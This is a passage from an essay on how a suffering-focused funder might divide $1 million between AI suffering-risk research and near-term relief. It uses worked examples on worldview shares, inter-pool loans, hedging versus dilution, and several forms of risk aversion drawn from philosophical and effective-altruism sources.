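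- In a compromise, two worldviews pool their money for a project that neither likes best. With equal budgets, each doubles the money going to the shared project, so each must think it at least half as good as its favourite. Rethink Priorities expects few projects to pass this test for worldviews that care about very different beneficiaries.
- In a trade, worldviews avoid projects that damage each other's aims. Donors who support gun rights and gun control could both give to Oxfam instead of cancelling each other out.
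- In a wager, one worldview gives up money now in return for more if the world turns out a certain way.
- In a loan, a worldview with urgent projects borrows from one whose projects can wait, and repays the money later.

Both sides can expect to gain from a wager when they disagree about the future. Suppose $100,000 moves from the relief pool to the research pool, and the research side promises to pay back $300,000 if transformative AI has not arrived by 2040. If the relief side puts the chance of repayment at 60%, it expects to receive $180,000. If the research side puts that chance at 20%, it expects to pay back only $60,000.

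Loans could greatly change the funder's spending because s-risk research may be useful only before advanced AI arrives. A research pool of $600,000 might borrow $200,000 a year from a relief pool of $400,000. Research would then receive 80% of the money for several years, although the funder had only 60% credence in the worldview behind it.

The main weakness of lending relief money to research is that the loan may not be repaid. When the debt is due, the research side may have no money, or may have found a new emergency that seems more important than repayment. Successful research could also persuade the funder to give research a larger share permanently, so the relief pool might get its loan back but lose much of its future income. A single funder can enforce the agreement but can also cancel it. Even if the loan is repaid, money returned in 2040 won't help patients who are in pain today.

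### How the choice of worldviews affects the shares

The philosopher Richard Chappell likes worldview diversification but thinks Open Philanthropy defined its original worldviews badly. The organization's support for global health appeared to rest on a worldview that counts only humans and only the near term, and Chappell finds neither restriction plausible. He points out that focusing consistently on the near term might put huge numbers of shrimp ahead of poor people, which is far from common sense.

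He would replace the old categories with pure suffering reduction, reliable growth in humanity's capacities, and long shots that could have a very high impact. Saving children in poor countries would then count mainly as building capacity, because healthy people go on to help others. Pain relief for human fetuses would belong with animal welfare, since it only reduces suffering.

A critic replied that a programme to build capacity would look nothing like today's global health work. It would favour people with the best prospects of contributing to society over those in extreme poverty, and spend more on education. Chappell answered that the much lower cost of helping people in poor countries probably outweighs differences in what people go on to contribute, and that preventing infant deaths is an extremely cheap way to build capacity. Another reader objected that many donors value saving lives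 for its own sake, and that Chappell's categories leave this out.

Chappell's categories are more useful than the old ones for a funder who gives priority to suffering, because they separate the relief that directly competes with s-risk research from work that mainly saves lives. A vaccination charity may have an excellent record of preventing deaths, but the funder would still need to ask how much suffering it prevents and whether treating pain or making slaughter more humane would prevent more.

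The number of categories can also change the shares. If the funder divides $1 million equally between research and relief, research gets $500,000. If the funder splits relief into human and animal pools and gives all three equal shares, research gets about $333,000, although nothing about the research has changed. To avoid this, the funder can set the total for relief first, then divide it between humans and animals.

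### Whether "work with feedback" is a worldview

Feedback is better understood as a method than as part of a worldview, because people want it to get better results and can use it under any of the four worldviews. Coefficient Giving makes a preference for evidence and feedback part of its Global Health and Wellbeing worldview, but farm welfare campaigns and experiments on language models get feedback too.

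Open Philanthropy came close to this view in 2018. It worried that if it funded only long-term work, it could not observe most of its impact or learn from its mistakes. Yet it saw no clear need to reserve money for projects with quick feedback, because its work on farm animals and criminal justice already seemed to be having some effect. It also considered treating sequence and cluster thinking as separate worldviews, and tentatively decided against it.

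There is a better case for treating distrust of untestable estimates as a worldview. Suppose the funder has 40% credence that such estimates shouldn't decide where money goes. Including this doubt in an expected-value calculation barely changes the result, because the remaining 60% multiplied by astronomical stakes still dominates. The 2018 plan called this approach question-begging, since it uses the method being doubted. Giving the doubt its own share of the money avoids this circularity.

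Coefficient Giving's main argument doesn't apply to this funder, however, because it is about people who disagree over whose welfare matters and over what timescale. This funder already cares about all suffering, regardless of who suffers or when. The funder may still be unsure how to compare a shrimp's pain with a person's, but that uncertainty also arises when comparing relief programs with each other. The disagreement over research versus relief is mostly about facts and methods.

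So the reason for protecting a share for relief has to be that the funder distrusts untestable estimates. A funder who trusts those estimates and only wants more feedback would do better to stay in AI suffering-risk research and pay for experiments that other researchers can repeat.

### Setting and reviewing the shares of the $1 million

A funder who does distrust such estimates could set the shares in five steps. The amounts are examples.

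1. Write down the credences and what they are about. The funder might have 60% credence that a careful but untestable estimate should guide spending, and 40% that tested results should come first. This gives a research pool of $600,000 and a relief pool of $400,000, so $400,000 moves instead of the proposed $500,000.
2. Decide what each pool may fund. Research projects must first pass the outside review and meet the other conditions for lowering the risk of backfire. Relief programmes must measure their effect on suffering against a comparison group. If too few research projects qualify, the pool keeps the rest of its money for later years or pays for better reviews.
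3. Choose grants by what the next dollar does. Zvi (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, describes a funding platform on which evaluators draw a curve for each organisation, showing how much they value additional money. They then take turns giving to whichever organisation has the highest remaining value. The funder can do the same within each pool. The first $200,000 for a research group may be worth much more than the next $200,000.
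4. Agree on transfers in advance. The research pool might borrow up to $100,000 a year if its proposals are unusually good, with a repayment date and a limit on the total debt.
5. Review the grants every year and the shares every three years. Frequent changes to the shares would make it hard for small organisations to hire, and would tempt the funder to react to whichever argument they had read most recently.

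The funder should also write down how new information will affect the money:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| A trial finds that a relief programme doesn't work | Replace it with another relief programme |
| Many well-tested relief programmes fail when they expand | Lower the credence in tested results |
| Reviewers find a likely way for a research project to do harm | Stop it before publication and keep the money in the research pool |
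| Reviewers conclude that most s-risk research is more likely to harm than help | Stop new research grants, whatever the credences |
| A large donor begins funding s-risk research | Look again at what the next dollar does there |
| Another year passes without an AI catastrophe | Leave the shares alone |

Open Philanthropy preferred to phase in large budget changes over several years, especially cuts. The funder could likewise reduce research funding to $800,000 in the first year and $600,000 in the second. That would give the research groups time to find other donors and the funder a year to check whether the chosen relief programmes can use the money well.

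## Whether near-term relief works as a hedge

Near-term relief doesn't hedge against harmful s-risk research. A hedge is something that does well when another holding does badly, as fire insurance pays out when a house burns down. Treating a patient's pain does about the same amount of good whether s-risk research has made astronomical suffering more or less likely. Moving money to relief reduces the funder's risk only because less money goes to the research.

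### Hedging and dilution

Suppose that spending the funder's whole budget on s-risk research would do 100 units of good if the research helps and 80 units of harm if it backfires. Spending it on relief would do 1 unit of good in either case. Spending it on a real hedge would do 60 units of harm if the research helps and 100 units of good if the research backfires.

| Budget | If the research helps | If it backfires |
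|---|---|---|
| All research | +100 | −80 |
| Half research, half unspent | +50 | −40 |
| Half research, half relief | +50.5 | −39.5 |
| Half research, half hedge | +20 | +10 |

Spending half the budget on relief is only half a unit better than leaving that half in the bank. To rule out a net loss, the funder would have to cut research to about $12,300, or 1.2% of the $1 million budget, so moving $500,000 is far from enough.

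Even these numbers overstate how well relief works as a hedge. In the earlier illustration, $500,000 of research might add 10 units of suffering, while the same money spent on relief prevented a billionth of a unit. Relief could offset a backfire at that rate only if the funder spent no more than about a hundredth of a cent on research.

With the hedge, the funder gains in both cases if research gets between 37.5% and 55.6% of the budget. At 47%, the gain is about 15 units either way. In exchange, the funder gives up most of the 100 units that successful research would have produced.

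If the research turns out to be useless, a funder who spent half the budget on relief will still have helped some patients, while one who spent everything on research will have helped nobody. That is a good reason to pay for relief if the main worry is waste, but the funder is worried that the research will backfire.

### When a funder has a reason to hedge

A risk-neutral funder, who cares only about expected value, has no reason to hedge if they have a precise probability that the research helps. On the numbers above, research is better than relief if that probability is above 45%, and worse if it is lower. Unless there are diminishing returns, a split is never better than the best single option. At a probability of 60%, for example, research is worth +28 and an even split with the hedge is worth +16.

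In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) accepts this conclusion for simple cases. He argues that people may be cautious with their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. Tomasik (2013) similarly advises donors to large charities to be roughly risk-neutral and not to diversify. He gives the opposite advice for small start-up charities, partly because donors can learn from supporting several. This could justify spreading money over several small s-risk projects, but it gives little reason to add a large malaria charity.

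Imprecise probabilities can supply a reason to hedge. Suppose the funder can say only that the chance of the research helping is somewhere between 30% and 70%:

| Expected value | At 30% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|
| All research | −26 | +46 |
| All hedge | +52 | −12 |
| All relief | +1 | +1 |
| Half research, half relief | −12.5 | +23.5 |
| Half research, half hedge | +13 | +17 |

In expectation, research and the hedge might each do harm alone, but an even split between them does more good than relief at every probability in the range. So if such a hedge existed, even Bradley and Steele's permissive rule would forbid giving everything to relief.

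### Portfolios that look good on every view

MichaelStJules, who questioned whether AI safety work reduces s-risks, has also argued that donors should judge a portfolio as a whole. A portfolio can look good on every view a donor finds plausible, even if each project in it looks harmful on at least one of those views.

In his example, a donor chooses among programmes for poor people, farmed animals and wild animals. Each range covers the expected good or harm that one unit of money might do to a group. Global health work might harm farmed animals, for instance, by leading people to eat more meat.

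| Programme | People | Farmed animals | Wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 100 to 200 | −300 to 50 | −50 to 50 |
| Farmed animal welfare | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 | −100 to 100 |
| Wild animal welfare | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| All three, with 1, 4 and 5 units of money | 10 to 290 | 50 to 4,100 | 50 to 5,450 |

Each programme might harm at least one group, but the combination helps all three even at the bottom of every range.

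A commenter objected that if the donor can add up the effects on the three groups, then at least one programme must already be better than doing nothing. In the worst case, the total effect per unit of money is −250 for global health, −10 for farmed animal welfare and +80 for wild animal welfare. The donor could spend all ten units on wild animals and be sure of at least +800, compared with +110 for the mix. The commenter worried that hedging therefore can't solve cluelessness, because a clueless donor has no such programme.

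MichaelStJules conceded the point for his example but described two situations in which hedging might still help. In one, the donor can't add up the effects because they don't know how much one species' welfare counts against another's. In the other, the projects' worst outcomes can't happen together. For example, two projects might each be worth anywhere from −1 to +2 but always add up to +1. He thought such perfect cancellation unrealistic, but wondered whether donors could find real projects whose combined range was positive.

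Another of his examples comes closer. A campaign that raises the price of fish may lead people to eat more chicken, and one that raises the price of chicken may lead them to eat more fish. Suppose each campaign removes 10 units of suffering from the species it targets and adds 6 to the other. A donor who doesn't know how fish suffering compares with chicken suffering can't tell whether either campaign does good. Together, the campaigns remove 4 units from each species, which is good however the donor weighs fish suffering against chicken suffering.

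The two campaigns hedge each other because each does well on the assumptions that make the other look harmful. Pain treatment and s-risk research don't hedge each other in this way. MichaelStJules expected his approach to shift some money towards s-risk work, since global health and extinction prevention might harm animals or future beings. On his view, s-risk work may be a hedge against what other donors are doing.

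### Two kinds of risk aversion

People are risk averse if they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. A donor can be averse to bad outcomes for the world, or to the possibility that their own money achieves nothing or does harm. These two kinds of risk aversion can favour opposite choices.

Suppose that, without the funder's money, there is a 10% chance of a terrible future with 1,000 units of suffering and a 90% chance of an ordinary one with 100. The funder can choose between relief, s-risk research that reliably helps in the terrible future, and s-risk research that has a one in three chance of making the terrible future worse:

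| Option | Suffering in the terrible future | Suffering in the ordinary future | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | 999 | 99 | 189 |
| Reliable research | 990 | 100 | 189 |
| Research that may backfire | 970, or 1,030 if it backfires | 100 | 189 |

A risk-neutral funder is indifferent between relief and the two kinds of research. A funder averse to making no difference prefers relief, because both kinds of research have a 90% chance of achieving nothing. A funder averse to bad outcomes for the world prefers reliable research to relief, because reliable research does all its good in the future where help is most needed.

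Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* models aversion to bad outcomes with a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that a cautious person sets below the improvement's probability. If the weight is the probability squared, relief scores −999 + 0.81 × 900 = −270. Reliable research scores −269.1 and research that may backfire scores −269.2, both slightly better than relief. But a funder who looked only at the worst outcome would choose relief over the research that may backfire, because the worst outcome is 999 units of suffering with relief and 1,030 with that research.

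Aversion to bad outcomes may also favour s-risk work over preventing extinction. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports an argument that people should usually be cautious when they take risks on behalf of others. On this argument, preventing extinction becomes less attractive because humanity's survival carries serious risks, some of which s-risk researchers are trying to reduce.

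Rethink Priorities applied several kinds of risk aversion to real and hypothetical projects. The scores below are powers of ten, so 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000, and −5 means more than 100,000 units of harm. The units differ between columns, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Project | Risk neutral | Averse to making no difference | Averse to bad outcomes | Averse to bad outcomes and unknown probabilities |
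|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier work on existential risk | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Safer work on existential risk | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both existential risk projects are hypothetical, and the scores are based on the assumption that their effects last between 10,000 and 100,000 years. The riskier project has a larger expected effect, but it is less likely to have any impact and more likely to make things worse.

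Even mild aversion to making no difference can rule out such work. Someone with this aversion might give up saving 10 people for certain only for at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000, while a risk-neutral person would accept a 1% chance. Rethink Priorities finds that the more cautious person should support none of the existential risk projects it assessed. This result depends on counting a project as making a difference only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. If lowering the probability of catastrophe also counts, the safer project keeps its score of 4 even with strong aversion to unknown probabilities.

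The study doesn't model future suffering risks or divided budgets, so the funder can't use it to decide how to split the money. But it gives a cautious funder a reason to look for s-risk projects with a low chance of backfiring before leaving the field. The study also found that in one case, at the highest level of one kind of risk aversion, the small chance that cage-free campaigns do great harm outweighed their likely benefits.

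### Whether the funder should care about making a difference

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that aversion to risk in one's own impact conflicts with pure benevolence. They discuss extinction rather than s-risks, but their argument applies to this funder too. In one of their examples, a coin toss and a donor's choice together determine how good the world is:

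| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Option A adds 10 however the coin lands. Option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, so a donor who is afraid enough of making no difference chooses A. But A gives the world equal chances of 20 and 10, while B gives it equal chances of 21 and 10, so anyone who cared only about how the world turns out would choose B.

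The problem can get worse when several people choose. Suppose two donors can each pick a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equal to a tenth of a life, or a risky one, which saves four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed, though nobody knows which. If both donors pick their safe projects, they save a net 3.8 lives, but if both pick their risky ones, they are certain to save four.

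Greaves and colleagues find a similar problem with aversion to unknown probabilities. Two donors each bet on an urn. One donor wins if the ball drawn is black, and the other wins if it is red. One urn holds equal numbers of black and red balls. The other holds an unknown mixture, but a winning bet on it saves slightly more lives. Donors who dislike unknown odds both choose the first urn. If both had chosen the second, one would have been sure to win, and they would have saved more lives.

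These examples weaken one of the most natural arguments for relief, which is that a donor may reasonably want evidence that their own gift helped someone. Greaves and colleagues suggest that such donors may be looking for meaning in their lives. But this funder wants to reduce suffering regardless of who suffers, and has no obvious reason to care whose money reduces it.

Aversion to making no difference might still be a useful rule of thumb. Donors usually know more about what their gifts change than about how much suffering the whole future will contain, so they may do more good by focusing on what their gifts change. That favours relief if the funder considers only its measured effects, but its long-run effects are much harder to know.

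*Better difference-making views* argues that consistent aversion to doing harm could stop people from acting at all. Suppose an action is equally likely to prevent a tornado or cause one. Acting doesn't change the overall chance of a tornado, but someone who gives extra weight to harms they cause would rather do nothing. A gift to a pain clinic can also have accidental effects like these, so a funder with this aversion might keep the money.

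One alternative in the essay is to give large gains and losses less than proportional weight. The arctangent function does this because it is steep near zero and flattens out in both directions. If the funder applies it to the first set of numbers in this section, relief is better unless the research has more than about a 75% chance of helping, compared with 45% for a risk-neutral funder. But if the funder measures everything in units 100 times as large, the threshold falls to 47%, although nothing about the projects has changed. A funder who relied on this method would need a reason for choosing the unit.

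### Candidates for a real hedge

A real hedge against backfire has to do more good if the research goes wrong, so the funder has to start from a particular way in which that could happen. The hedges below are possibilities rather than proven methods:

| How the research might backfire | Possible hedge | How the hedge might do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a published method to build a spiteful AI | Tests that detect spite | Malicious developers learn how to hide it |
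| A cheap fix leads AI companies to spend less on oversight | Independent oversight of training | Companies cut their own oversight further |
| Better alignment makes near misses more likely | Checks for flipped signs and similar errors | Companies become overconfident and release systems too early |
| The research rests on a mistaken argument | Outside critics | They stop useful work or draw attention to dangerous ideas |

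Like the outside reviewers discussed earlier, critics help only if they can tell harmful research from useful research and reach the researchers before publication. Suppose they cost very little, and stop harmful research half the time and useful research a fifth of the time. With the earlier numbers, the average result is +80 if the research would help and −40 if it would backfire. Splitting the money evenly between research and relief gives almost the same loss but a gain of only +50.5. If the critics stopped both kinds of research half the time, the results would be +50 and −40, the same as leaving half the money unspent.

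Even excellent critics could only prevent the harm, raising the −80 to zero, whereas the hypothetical hedge produces 100 units of good after a backfire.

Paying critics to change other donors' minds has a further problem. Research that might do great harm might also do great good, and *Better difference-making views* points out that persuading others to abandon risky work also removes its possible benefits. A funder averse to causing harm would have to count those lost benefits as harm they had caused, and so might be as reluctant to pay for the critics as for the research.

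Work that limits misuse is closer to ordinary insurance. Suppose spending the whole budget on it would do 200 units of good if someone misuses the research and 5 units of harm otherwise. A funder who spends 71% on research and 29% on this work gains about 70 units if the research helps and roughly breaks even if someone misuses it. But the funder still loses about 58 units if the research backfires in any other way. This kind of hedge covers only the dangers the funder has foreseen.

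MichaelStJules notes that donors don't always have to pay for a hedge alongside the project, because they can sometimes deal with side effects later or rely on others to do so. The funder could keep some money in reserve in case somebody misuses a published method. But this works only if people notice the harm in time, and they may not with s-risk research.

Whether these projects do good on their own is no clearer than whether s-risk research does. But for a hedge, that matters less than how its results relate to those of the research. The invented hedge is useful even though it does harm whenever the research helps, because it does good when the research backfires. The funder needs evidence that the projects' results would also be opposite to those of the research, which may be as hard to find as evidence about the research itself.

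If both projects depend on the same mistaken assumption, they may fail together. For example, tests for spite and research on its causes might both give malicious people ideas. If the research did 80 units of harm and the supposed hedge did 60, an even split between them would lose 70 units instead of gaining 10. Splitting the budget evenly between the research and relief would lose only 39.5.
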